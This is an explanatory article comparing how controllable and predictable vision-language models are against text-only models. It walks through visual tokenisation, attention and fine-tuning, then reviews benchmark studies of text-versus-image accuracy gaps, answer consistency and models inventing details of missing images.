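# Controllability and predictability of vision-language models compared with text-only models

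## How an image reaches a language model, and what controllable and predictable mean

Unlike a text-only language model, a vision-language model accepts images as well as text. A user can give it a photograph, a chart or a scanned invoice with a question or an instruction, and it replies in text. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models accept images, as do open models such as Qwen3-VL, whose weights anyone can download.

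Developers build most vision-language models by taking a finished text-only model, called the backbone, and adding parts that convert images into a form it can process. This addition affects controllability, which is how reliably an instruction produces the intended change in the output, and predictability, which is how well anyone can foresee the output. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) lists controllability among the field's open problems because attempts to enforce a style or keep certain content out of an answer still work imperfectly.

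The example throughout is a street photograph. A woman stands beside a red bicycle, a dog sits near her on the pavement, and a white van is parked at the kerb. Brick shopfronts line the street behind them, one with a large sale poster in its window, and the road is wet from rain. The user attaches the photograph and types "describe only the objects, not the background". People and animals count as objects in computer vision, so a good reply covers the woman, the bicycle, the dog and the van, and leaves out the shopfronts, the poster and the wet road.

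### From pixels to visual tokens

A language model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one. A picture has no words to split. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, dealt with this by cutting the picture into a grid of small squares, or patches, turning every patch into a vector, and treating the row of vectors as if it were a sentence. A picture H pixels high and W pixels wide, with patches P pixels on each side, yields

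$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

patches. A row of vectors no longer records which patch lay above which, so the network adds to each vector another one that stands for its position. Before training, these position vectors contain nothing about the two-dimensional layout. The network has to learn every spatial relation between patches from examples.

The image encoder is the network that processes the patches. Developers usually use an existing one, and CLIP is a common choice. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes how CLIP is trained to give a picture and its own caption similar vectors, and to keep the captions of other pictures further away. This training favours information that distinguishes one caption from another, which may not include every detail needed to answer a later question.

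The encoder's vectors do not yet fit the backbone, so a projector maps them into the space of its word vectors. In the model LLaVA, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, used about the simplest projector possible, a single matrix W of learned numbers:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v)$$

Here X_v is the picture, g is the encoder and Z_v holds the encoder's vectors. H_v holds the visual tokens, which have the same length as word vectors and can appear beside them in the input.

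*ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version of this design from the company Zyphra. Its patches measure 14 by 14 pixels, and its projector, a small two-layer network, merges each block of two by two patches into one visual token. If the street photograph measures 1,120 by 840 pixels, the encoder produces 80 × 60 = 4,800 patch vectors and the backbone receives 1,200 visual tokens. Commercial models divide images about as finely. Anthropic counts one visual token for each block of 28 by 28 pixels, which again gives 1,200 for the photograph, and OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* divides a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into 1,024 patches. The user's seven-word instruction comes to perhaps ten tokens.

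*Pretraining of Medical Visual Encoders Toward Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the projector from two other kinds of design. One uses a small set of learned queries to extract and compress the image information first, and the other lets image and text interact inside many layers of the backbone. The projector is typical of current models, according to *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). A few developers do not start from a finished backbone. The model in *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), for example, learned from a mixture of vision and language data from the start, so it has no text-only original to compare it with.

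### Predicting the next word from both

A language model writes one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. For a prompt of text tokens x and an answer y₁ to yₙ, a text-only model gives the whole answer the probability

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x,\, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

A vision-language model keeps the formula and adds the visual tokens v to the right of the bar, among the things on which each prediction depends:

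$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid v, x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid v,\, x,\, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

The formula allows the prediction to depend on the picture but does not require it to. If the probabilities are nearly the same whatever picture v represents, the model is in effect answering from the text alone. The formula also doesn't specify which of the 1,200 visual tokens matter for the request. The model has to infer this from x, using attention.

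Attention is a way of mixing information between tokens. In the form that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced, the network computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it compares that token's query with the keys of the other tokens, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions:

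$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, d_k is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights. When the model has written "a red" and needs the next word, the tokens from the bicycle's part of the picture should get most of the weight. Softmax never returns exactly zero, so the tokens from the sale poster and the wet road keep some share in the sum, however small. An instruction to leave out the background can shrink that share, but it doesn't delete the tokens.

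The order of the input also matters. In a language model, each text token can use information only from the tokens before it. ZAYA1-VL-8B places the picture first and lets the visual tokens use information from one another in both directions, but not from the question that follows. The backbone therefore computes the same visual tokens whether the user asks about the objects or the background. The question can affect only what later tokens take from the visual tokens.

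### Prior knowledge and fine-tuning

A backbone already has a lot of prior knowledge, meaning knowledge that a model learned in training and may answer from without using the input. For example, a model asked for the colour of a stop sign painted blue may answer "red" from prior knowledge.

The imbalance between text and visual training gives some reason to expect trouble here. The base training of Zyphra's text-only model used 12 trillion tokens, according to *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026). Shapourian and colleagues turned that model into ZAYA1-VL-8B with about 134 billion tokens in the two main stages, roughly a ninetieth as many. Only about 9 billion of those were answer tokens, the ones the model was scored on. The proportion varies between developers. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives about 2.2 trillion tokens for the visual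 stages, including plain text mixed in to preserve the backbone's language ability. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Seeing or Knowing?* that this imbalance leads models to rely heavily on prior knowledge when they answer questions about an image. Token counts alone do not show whether they are right, because a small amount of well-chosen training can change a model's behaviour a good deal.

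A backbone learns to use visual tokens through fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples. Liu and colleagues first froze the encoder and the backbone and trained only the projector, on 595,000 pairs of pictures and captions. Then they trained the projector and the backbone together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about pictures. Because this second stage changes the backbone, the backbone may lose some of its earlier skill at following instructions.

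In the caption stage, the researchers paired each picture with a request for a brief description, drawn at random from a list, and used the existing caption as the correct answer. The caption's writer had already decided whether to mention the background, for example. This matters for control because the wording of the request has no connection to what the answer covers. A model has to learn that connection from the instruction examples that come afterwards.

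### What a photograph brings along

A person who describes the street in words chooses what to include. "A woman stands beside a red bicycle" leaves out the poster and the wet road. A photograph includes whatever was in front of the camera, and every part of it becomes visual tokens. The difference is one of degree, because a user can also paste a forty-page contract into a text-only model to ask about one clause. But that user can delete the other pages, while cropping helps less with a photograph in which the woman stands directly in front of the poster.

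Bordes and colleagues also note that language is discrete, whereas visual concepts do not always divide into separate pieces. Liu and colleagues reproduce a training picture of people loading luggage into a car, with five captions. The car appears in them as a "black vehicle", a "vehicle", an "SUV", a "sport utility vehicle" and, loosely, a "van". Only two of the captions mention the parking garage. All five are acceptable descriptions, so a tester cannot check a description against a single correct string and has to decide beforehand which differences count.

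### Controllability and predictability

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, give controllability a formal definition that they borrow from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems. Start from an initial state x₀, such as an opening prompt. The reachable set consists of every output value that some sequence of t further inputs u, drawn from the set U of allowed inputs, can bring about:

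$$R(x_0, U, t) = \{\, y : \text{some } u_0,\dots,u_{t-1} \in U \text{ give } y_t = y \,\}$$

A model is controllable on a set of outputs Y′ if, for some number of turns t, the reachable set equals Y′ from every starting point. Cheng and colleagues defined this for language models and for models that generate pictures, but the definition also works for vision-language models if the photograph counts as part of the starting point. For the street scene, Y′ might contain three kinds of description: objects only, background only, and both. Controllability then requires that the user can get any of the three, from this photograph and from any other.

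The definition is too broad for practical purposes because it requires only that some input produce the desired output. If the only prompt that produces the objects-only description is an odd string of words found after a thousand attempts, the description counts as reachable even though an ordinary user cannot get it. Controllability here therefore means that the instruction a person would naturally write reliably produces the intended change.

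Predictability concerns what somebody can know in advance. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines it as the extent to which people can anticipate the key indicators of how well a system does, such as correctness or safety. In its simpler form, the paper's measure of unpredictability is

$$Q = \min_{\hat{p} \in F} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, S(\hat{p}(V \mid i, s, u),\, v)\,\big]$$

A forecaster p̂ from some family F takes the input i, the system s and the user u, and assigns probabilities to the outcome V. S penalizes the distance between the forecast and the actual outcome v, 𝔼 is the average over many cases, and Q is the average penalty of the best forecaster in F. One possible penalty is the squared difference between the forecast probability of a correct answer and the result, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. With this penalty, if a model describes seven photographs in ten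 correctly and nothing reveals which seven, the best forecast is always 0.7 and the average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A user without a forecasting system can judge predictability more simply, by whether the model gives the same answer to inputs with the same meaning and whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

A model can have either property without the other. One that replies "A man is walking a dog" to every photograph and every instruction is predictable but not controllable. Its reply to the street scene is always wrong, but anybody can foresee it, so Q is zero. Its reachable set has only one member, so no instruction can change the reply. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses this kind of case to argue that predictability is worth having only when it comes with good performance. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study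 on Key Issues* (2022) separates predictability from reliability for the same reason, since failure can be predictable. A model can also be controllable but not predictable. It might switch from describing objects to describing the background whenever the user asks, yet name a different selection of objects, some of them wrong, each time the user repeats the request for objects.

### Three ways the street description can fail

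Suppose a model is asked to "describe only the objects, not the background" and its reply begins, "The red bicycle is on sale at half price." The model has applied the words on the poster in the shop window to the bicycle. This error is called fixation on an irrelevant detail. Researchers call such a detail a distractor, meaning content that is irrelevant to the question and doesn't change the correct answer. Large printed words are an obvious candidate, but any conspicuous part of the picture could be a distractor.

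Another reply might be, "A woman is riding a red bicycle while a dog runs beside her." Every object in it is in the photograph, but the relations are wrong, since the woman is standing next to the bicycle and the dog is sitting. This error is called a relation hallucination, and a check that only compares lists of objects will miss it. The cause may be prior knowledge, since written text probably describes women riding bicycles more often than standing next to them. The encoder may also have failed to preserve the layout, and we can't tell which from the reply alone.

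Or the model writes: "A woman stands beside a red bicycle, with a dog near her and a white van at the kerb. Behind them, brick shopfronts line a street still wet from rain." This reply gets the output scope wrong, meaning which parts of the image an answer covers, in how much detail and at what length. Careful people could disagree about whether the van was background if it stood far down the road. But the shopfronts and wet street are clearly background, which the user explicitly ruled out. The reply contains no false statement, so a tester who counted only factual errors would give it full marks.

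## Setting up a fair comparison with a text-only model

To find out what an image contributed to a model's response, a tester needs a second run that differs from the first in only one respect. Suppose a user gives a vision-language model a photograph of a street and asks for objects only, but the model also describes the shopfronts. The photograph may not be the cause, because a text-only model given a written description of the same street might have mentioned the shopfronts too.

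### Three comparisons

A tester can arrange this in three ways, each of which changes a different thing.

| Comparison | First run | Second run | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same content | Vision-language model, content as text | Same model, content as an image | Effect of the form of the input |
| Added image | Vision-language model, text task alone | Same model, same task plus an image it does not need | Effect of having an image present |
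| Before and after | Backbone, text task | Vision-language model built from it, same text task | Effect of visual training |

The same-content comparison uses one model with the same weights in both runs, so training cannot explain a difference. The drop in accuracy is the modality gap:

$$\text{gap} = A_{\text{text}} - A_{\text{image}}$$

Here A is the share of questions the model answers correctly, and a positive gap means the model does worse with images. Some papers use "modality gap" for a different quantity, the distance between image vectors and text vectors inside a model.

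The added-image comparison tests attention to irrelevant image content, using text that is complete by itself. For example, a user might ask for the sum of three prices and attach the street photograph, which has no bearing on the sum. If the answer changes, the presence of the photograph changed it.

The before-and-after comparison needs no images. The tester gives the same text task to the backbone and to the finished vision-language model (for example, Zyphra's ZAYA1-8B and ZAYA1-VL-8B) to see how visual training changed the model's language skills. This works only if the developer has released both models.

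Someone who replaces a text-only model with a vision-language model, and typed input with images, may want to know the total loss. It has two parts:

$$A_{\text{backbone, text}} - A_{\text{VLM, image}} = (A_{\text{backbone, text}} - A_{\text{VLM, text}}) + (A_{\text{VLM, text}} - A_{\text{VLM, image}})$$

Suppose the backbone scores 80% on a set of typed questions, and the vision-language model scores 77% when the questions are typed and 70% when they are given as images. Of the ten points lost, three come from visual training and seven from the form of the input. Separating the two losses is useful because a user can recover only the seven points by typing the questions.

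### When the questions differ

Syal, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue-Based Framework for Correcting Multimodal Errors in AI-Assisted STEM Education*, tested versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT on textbook physics. The models averaged 96% on 100 text-only questions. On 44 questions that needed a diagram, graph or table, Claude scored 64%, ChatGPT 70% and Gemini 89%. The researchers attribute the lower scores to a "Multimodal Interference Effect", in which having to process images worsens performance.

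We cannot tell from the scores how large that loss is, because the 44 questions are different problems from the 100 and may simply be harder. The text questions also went to variants that the developers had optimized for reasoning, such as Claude Opus 4.1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the questions with images. Only the prompt for the image questions included instructions to round to two decimal places and leave out extra commentary. People marked the text answers, and language models marked the others. Any of these differences could move a score by several points.

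Syal and colleagues acknowledge the problem of the model variants, and the comparison matters less for their main aim, which was to test a way of correcting errors. They also have better evidence that images caused trouble, because they read the 34 wrong answers to the image questions and found that half came purely from misreading the picture. It is still unclear from this study whether the images account for most of the drop of 8 to 30 points.

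A matched comparison would describe each diagram in words and give one model both forms of the question, with the same prompt and marking. This is difficult in physics because the description can change the question. A description of a velocity-time graph that mentions the slope includes part of what the student is meant to work out, and one that lists every point on the line makes the question a different kind of puzzle.

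### The same question in three forms

The easiest way to make an image with exactly the same content as a text is to take a picture of the text. Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, used this idea to build a test called REST and ran it on 15 models. Each question comes in three forms: typed text, a picture of the whole question, and a mix in which part of the question is a picture and the rest is typed.

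The questions come from four sets. Three already existed: MMLU (a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions), ARC (school science questions) and GSM-Symbolic (arithmetic word problems). The researchers wrote the fourth, SoEBench, which has 150 puzzles such as "2A + B = 15", where every letter stands for a whole number from 1 to 9. No model could have seen these puzzles in training.

The researchers wanted to know whether anything besides misreading the words makes a model answer worse when a question is printed in an image. They left out long questions and mathematical typesetting, and printed the rest in large, sharp black letters. They then had each model transcribe every image, and for the main scores they counted only the questions whose letters and digits that model had copied perfectly. Where possible, they also set the models to always choose the most probable token, so that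 the answers would depend little on chance.

They report two main measures. The Render-Equivalence Rate (RER) is the share of questions to which the model gives the same answer in all three forms, whether or not the answer is right:

$$\text{RER} = \frac{\text{questions with the same answer in all three forms}}{\text{all questions}}$$

The Cross-Modality Failure Rate (CFR) leaves out the questions that the model never solves. Of the rest, it is the share that the model solves in one or two forms but not in all three:

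$$\text{CFR} = \frac{\text{questions right in one or two forms}}{\text{questions right in at least one form}}$$

Here are ten invented multiple-choice questions and a model's answers to them.

| Question | Correct | Text | Mixed | Image | Same answer? | Forms right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | B | Yes | 3 |
| 2 | C | C | C | C | Yes | 3 |
| 3 | A | A | A | A | Yes | 3 |
| 4 | D | D | D | D | Yes | 3 |
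| 5 | B | B | B | B | Yes | 3 |
| 6 | A | C | C | C | Yes | 0 |
| 7 | D | D | D | A | No | 2 |
| 8 | B | B | C | B | No | 2 |
| 9 | C | A | C | C | No | 2 |
| 10 | A | B | D | C | No | 0 |

The model gives the same answer to questions 1 to 6 in all three forms, so its RER is 6/10, or 60%. Question 6 counts because the model gives the same answer each time, even though that answer is wrong. The CFR excludes questions 6 and 10. The model gets three of the remaining eight questions right in only two forms, so its CFR is 3/8, or 37.5%.

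The model also gets seven questions right in each form, so its modality gap is zero, even though its answer depended on the form of the question in four cases out of ten. To assess predictability, a tester needs the RER or a similar measure as well as the gap.

In the real test, the RER ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini, which still had a CFR of 8.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached an RER of 90.3%, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B was the best open model at 84.7%. Increasing InternVL3's size from 14 to 78 billion parameters raised its RER only from 78.4% to 80.8%, and Qwen2.5-VL did slightly worse at 72 billion than at 32 billion.

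The lowest scores probably reflect weak models more than the effect of images. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny got 29.5% of the typed MMLU questions right, and guessing would give about 25%. A model that is close to guessing will often give three different answers whatever form the question takes. The puzzles have a similar effect, since there are many ways to get a number wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had an RER of 87.6% on the science questions and 13.3% on the puzzles, fewer than half of which it could solve in any one form. REST also has no version in which the text is only reworded, so we can't tell how many of these changes rewording alone would have produced.

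Misreading explains little of the inconsistency. When van Sprang and colleagues put back the questions that a model had transcribed wrongly, no RER fell by more than 1.6 points. This check is limited because the models transcribed and solved the problems in separate runs, and a model might read carefully in one and carelessly in the other. But *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Models scored 7.2 points lower on average when they saw problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics, as images rather than text, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B had the largest drop. In 92.36% of the cases they answered wrongly, the models had extracted the text correctly. Larger and more recent models still lost 2.5 points on these problems, and 7.5 on a harder set of graduate-level science questions.

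*Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the gap between text and image scores. Across seven models, answers were 5 to 19 times shorter when the questions came as images, because the models skipped the working. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93.6% on school arithmetic problems given as text but 30.7% when they were given as images. GPT-5.2 scored 95.8% on the same problems as text and 96.5% as images. In REST, every model was told to reason step by step in every form, which may be why most of its gaps are much smaller than Qwen3-VL-8B's.

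Models often do better with text than with images. Van Sprang and colleagues conclude that this advantage is inherent, but their results don't show that. Most of their models did do better with text on the existing question sets. GPT-4o-mini, for example, scored 84.4% on typed MMLU questions and 77.0% on the images. But those questions may have appeared as text in the models' training data, which would give the typed form an unfair advantage. On the new puzzles, six of the 15 models did better with images, among them InternVL3-2B (33.3% against 14.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (97.3% against 96.7%, a difference of one puzzle out of 150).

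### Changing only the appearance

A question printed as an image must have a font, size and colour, unlike one given as text. In REST+, a harder version of the test with no mixed form, van Sprang and colleagues printed each of 1,085 MMLU questions in ten ways. Nine cover every combination of three fonts and three resolutions (50, 100 and 200 dots per inch), and the tenth uses coloured letters.

The best RER fell to 72.1%, for InternVL3-14B, and GPT-5-mini's fell to 67.6%. These scores are much lower than those from REST, but a model now has to give the same answer across up to eleven versions instead of three. If each extra version had an independent 3% chance of changing the answer, the RER would be 94% over three versions and 74% over eleven. The two tests can rank models, but a drop in RER between them does not show that changing fonts does more harm than changing from text to image.

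Low resolution hurt some models because they could no longer read the words. Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed only 57.4% of the images perfectly at 50 dots per inch, compared with 94.3% at 200. Its RER over all questions was 53.6% at 50 dots per inch and 76.3% at 200, but the difference disappeared on the images it had transcribed perfectly. By contrast, GPT-5-mini's RER was lower at 50 dots per inch (75.1%) than at 200 (84.0%) even on images it had transcribed perfectly.

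The result for colour is weaker than it looks. Most models reportedly did better with coloured letters than with black ones, especially red and yellow. GPT-5-mini scored 89.9% with yellow, 87.5% with black and 80.4% with blue. But every question appeared in black and in only one of six colours, so each colour was tested on a different set of about 180 questions. The physics study had the same problem on a larger scale. With 180 questions, a score near 85% has a margin of error of about plus or minus five points, and the best of six such scores will usually beat the average by luck.

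Font made almost no difference in REST+, where most models stayed within two points, but Sun and colleagues saw accuracy shift by up to 47 points with the font. The choice of fonts is a likelier explanation than the one Sun and colleagues suggest, which is that they measured accuracy while REST+ measured consistency. REST+ also reports accuracy by font, and it hardly changed. The worst font in Sun and colleagues' study imitates handwriting, whereas van Sprang and colleagues checked that people could read all the REST+ fonts even at the lowest resolution. In *VISTA-Bench*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary fonts gave similar results, but a brush script lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score on MMLU from 68.5% to 64.5%.

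Appearance seems to matter more when the text is long. In *Same Semantics, Different Paths*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented long documents as images of pages and kept the question about them as typed text. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.1 out of 100 with the page images and 55.6 with the same documents as text. On shorter documents, its score fell from 39.6 to 29.9 when the researchers made the fonts, colours and spacing more irregular but kept the wording the same. Most of that drop came from tasks that required finding one fact in the document.

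The gap between scores on typed questions and on questions printed in images depends on the set-up, even for one model and one source of questions, so a gap reported without its set-up is hard to interpret. In Sun and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2's score on MMLU fell 1.4 points, from 92.3% to 90.9%. On the 500 text-only knowledge questions that VISTA-Bench takes from MMLU, its score fell 13 points, from 83.2% to 70.2%. The typed scores differ by nine points between the studies, so something besides the printing must have differed, perhaps the selection of questions or the settings for reasoning.

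Replacing text with images can raise or lower a model's score on real documents. On questions about scientific articles, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% with text and 77.3% with images of the original pages. On encyclopedia articles, its score fell from 97.5% with text to 71.7% with images. They attribute the improvement on scientific articles to training on many documents of that kind. However, they converted only the relevant pages to images, which may also have made the answers easier to find.

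### Replacing words with pictures

Printed text in an image tests whether a model can use the words, but not whether it can recognize a dog. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaces some of the words in MMLU questions with pictures of the things they name and leaves the rest as text. In one question, pictures replaced "cards", "aces" and "gas tank", and 11 of the 42 models tested answered the text-only version correctly but the version with pictures incorrectly.

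The researchers used Google's Gemini models to choose words that a picture could replace and to generate the pictures. They then used Gemini 2.0 Flash to filter the results, keeping only pictures that preserved the meaning of the sentence. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly as text, failed with the chosen words deleted, and succeeded again with captions of the pictures in their place. This left 1,516 questions with 6,946 pictures, about four and a half per question.

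Every model did worse with the pictures, by 19.6 points on average. The losses ranged from 4.2 points for Gemini-3-Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B. Among other recent commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 5.7 points, Gemini-3.1-Pro 6.2 and GPT-5.2 8.5. The filters raise these figures somewhat, because they keep only questions that depend on the missing words. A picture of an unimportant object in an exam question would presumably lower a model's score less.

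Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, lost 10.1 points on average, and the others lost 25.5. Since reasoning models also tend to be newer and better overall, the averages alone don't show that reasoning is the cause of the difference. Comparing models from the same family is more informative. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 21.1 points and its reasoning version lost 12.0, while the 4-billion-parameter model lost 18.4 and its reasoning version lost 10.9. Telling an ordinary model to think step by step had mixed effects, widening the gap for the smaller Qwen3-VL model and narrowing it for the larger.

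More computing power in training helped only a little. Among open models without special reasoning training, the gap was about 2.8 points smaller for each tenfold increase. Computing power accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between models, so the trend is too loose for a reliable forecast. But if it held, closing a 25-point gap would take nine such increases, or a billion times the computing power, so scale alone seems unlikely to close the gap.

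Two features of the test might lower a model's performance even if it recognized every picture. First, a picture takes up many more tokens than the word it replaces, and the longer input might cause errors. To check this, Hua and colleagues restored the words and added blank white images the same size as the pictures. Second, the image encoder might degrade any information that passes through it. To check this, they replaced each word with an image of the printed word. They ran both checks on nine models, six of which are in the table.

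| Model | Text | Text plus white images | Printed words as images | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 92.5% | 93.5% | 91.7% | 88.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4% | 98.3% | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 70.7% | 71.4% | 69.0% | 52.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 94.3% | 93.8% | 87.3% | 68.5% |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 71.0% | 70.2% | 31.5% | 30.1% |

Adding white images changed accuracy by a point at most, so the extra length is harmless. Showing words as printed text in images lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 7 points in seven of the nine models, and most of their loss appeared only with real pictures. The other two, LLaVA-OV-7B and the small InternVL3-1B, lost nearly everything as soon as a word became an image of any kind. For a strong model, then, the main difficulty is connecting a picture to the concept that the question needs.

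### Does a picture ever equal a word?

One possible objection is that the two versions of a question differ in content. The word "dog" covers every dog, while a picture shows one dog of a particular breed and size, so the reader has to decide whether it stands for "dog", "pet" or "Labrador". If the picture is ambiguous, a wrong answer doesn't show a weakness in the model, and some of the gap comes from the test.

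Hua and colleagues concede that perfect equivalence is impossible and aim only for a reader to be able to recover the intended word from the picture. To test this, they asked two annotators to pick the word for each of 213 pictures, drawn from 57 questions, from four options. The annotators were right 92.0% and 89.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

This answers part of the objection, since the pictures clearly carry meaning. But choosing from four options is easier than finding the word unaided, and the wrong options were often far off. One question, for example, offered "doubly linked list" alongside "computers". One of the two annotators was also an author of the study. And with an error rate of about 10% per picture, four and a half pictures per question and independent errors, nearly 40% of the questions would contain at least one picture that a person misidentifies.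 The true share is probably lower, because the errors clustered in specialized subjects such as virology. The study lacks a group of people who answer the complete questions in both forms. If they also lost four points, Gemini-3-Flash's gap would not be evidence of a weakness in the model.

The caption filter gives some further reassurance, since at least one model could turn every set of pictures into words that yield the right answer. But a Gemini model did the filtering and another Gemini model came out best, which raises a suspicion of favouritism. The researchers therefore repeated the two filters that depend most on the choice of model with GPT-5-mini. The ranking of nine models stayed the same, but Gemini-3-Flash's gap grew from 4.2 to 7.7 points and Claude Opus 4.6's from 5.7 to 8.1. The pictures still came from Gemini. When the researchers used pictures from the web instead, on 376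 questions for which they had both kinds, accuracy fell by another 4.6 points on average, which they attribute to extra details in the web pictures. The order of the models seems fairly reliable, more so than the size of any one gap.

### Two notations for the same thing

*SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this objection by using subjects that have both a written and a drawn notation. Chess players can record a position as a line of letters and numbers or as a diagram of the board, though the diagram does not always show a few details, such as the right to castle. Chemists write a molecule as a string of symbols or draw its structure, musicians have a letter notation as well as sheet music, and mathematicians can draw a network as points and lines or write it as a table of ones and zeros. Software converts one form into the other. The researchers tested 21 models on 3,200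 questions with four options each.

GPT-5 got 80.4% right from the written notation and 63.2% from the drawings, and it chose the same option in both forms for 62.7% of the questions. To judge that last number, one needs to know how often the answers would match by luck. If a model is right with probability p in one form and q in the other, and the two answers have nothing to do with each other, they match with probability

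$$pq + \frac{(1-p)(1-q)}{3}$$

The first term is the chance that both answers are right, and the second is the chance that both are the same one of the three wrong options. For GPT-5 this gives 0.508 + 0.024, or about 53%. Its actual agreement is only about ten points higher. Tang and colleagues use the same calculation, with equal accuracy in both forms, to argue that most models agree with themselves little more than two unrelated models of the same skill would.

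The gap between text and image scores varies widely by subject. GPT-5 did slightly better with chess diagrams (74.6%) than with written positions (71.0%), but in music it fell from 80.6% with letters to 34.3% with sheet music. On networks, Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 97.4% with text to 39.4% with images. So one notation can be harder to use than another that holds the same information. The written form can be the harder one, because language models split chess and chemistry strings into tokens at points that make no sense. Tang and colleagues suspect that this lowers the text scores in those subjects. But when they forced Qwen2.5-VL-72B to split chess positions sensibly, its accuracy stayed at 54%, possibly because it had never trained on text split that way.

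Hua and colleagues compared eight models' scores on SEAM and the TokenSwap test. Models that did well on one tended to do well on the other, with correlations of 0.81 for text and 0.91 for images. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no linear relation.) But the correlation for the gap between a model's text and image scores was −0.03. On this evidence, how much a model loses when pictures replace words doesn't help predict how much it loses when a diagram replaces a formula.

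Hua and colleagues take this to mean that the tests capture different aspects of the gap. That is plausible, since recognizing a gas tank and following the lines of a network are different skills. But there are two simpler explanations. With eight models, the data are compatible with a true correlation between about −0.7 and 0.7. Some of the models were also too weak for SEAM to reveal a gap. InternVL2.5-8B got 32.4% right from text and 33.7% from drawings, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so it had little accuracy to lose. On TokenSwap, it started at 75.6% and lost 37.4 points.

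There is better evidence that the gap is stable when the kind of picture stays the same. Hua and colleagues put pictures from their test into 73 arithmetic word problems and ran nine models on them. The models that lost most on the exam questions also lost most here, with a correlation of 0.98. A tester should therefore measure the gap on the kind of image users will send. Printed text is a reasonable stand-in for scanned invoices, and something like SEAM is closer to technical drawings.

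A street photograph has no exact written equivalent, and none of these tests uses such photographs. The closest test is a small chess experiment that van Sprang and colleagues added to REST. They asked yes-or-no questions about positions shown as text, as a drawn board and as a photograph of a real board. GPT-5-mini answered 96.4% correctly from the text and 94.0% from the drawing, but only 61.5% from the photograph. Guessing would get about half right.

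## Testing whether the answer follows the image or prior knowledge, as instructed

The simplest way to check whether a model uses a photograph is to ask about the photograph without attaching it. If a user types "What colour is the bicycle?" and attaches nothing, the model should point out that the photograph is missing. A model that replies "red" has answered from prior knowledge or made the colour up, and it may do the same when the photograph is attached.

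### Removing the image

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran this check on frontier models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They define a mirage as an answer that describes nonexistent visual input without expressing uncertainty or admitting to an assumption. They distinguish this from hallucination, in which a model adds false details to a real task or input. A mirage can be correct, because the wording of a question sometimes gives the answer away.

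The Phantom-0 test has 200 open questions in 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, licence plates and crowds. Each question asks about an image that isn't provided. GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed doubt, and the mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither. The models averaged over 60%, and newer versions sometimes had higher rates than older ones. When asked to estimate the size of a crowd, Gemini-3-Pro replied that there were ninety-eight people in the image. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. The criterion is loose, since a general reply that describes no picture would also count as a mirage, but the published examples contain a lot of invented visual detail.

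Some instructions make models more likely to invent details of a missing image. Adding "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data" raised most models' rates of invention to between 90% and 100%, though a user who writes that sentence presumably wants fewer inventions. The line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rates sharply, even in the public chat interfaces, where models otherwise detect a missing image more often than in the developer interfaces. Software that sends images automatically could easily include such a line when the upload has failed.

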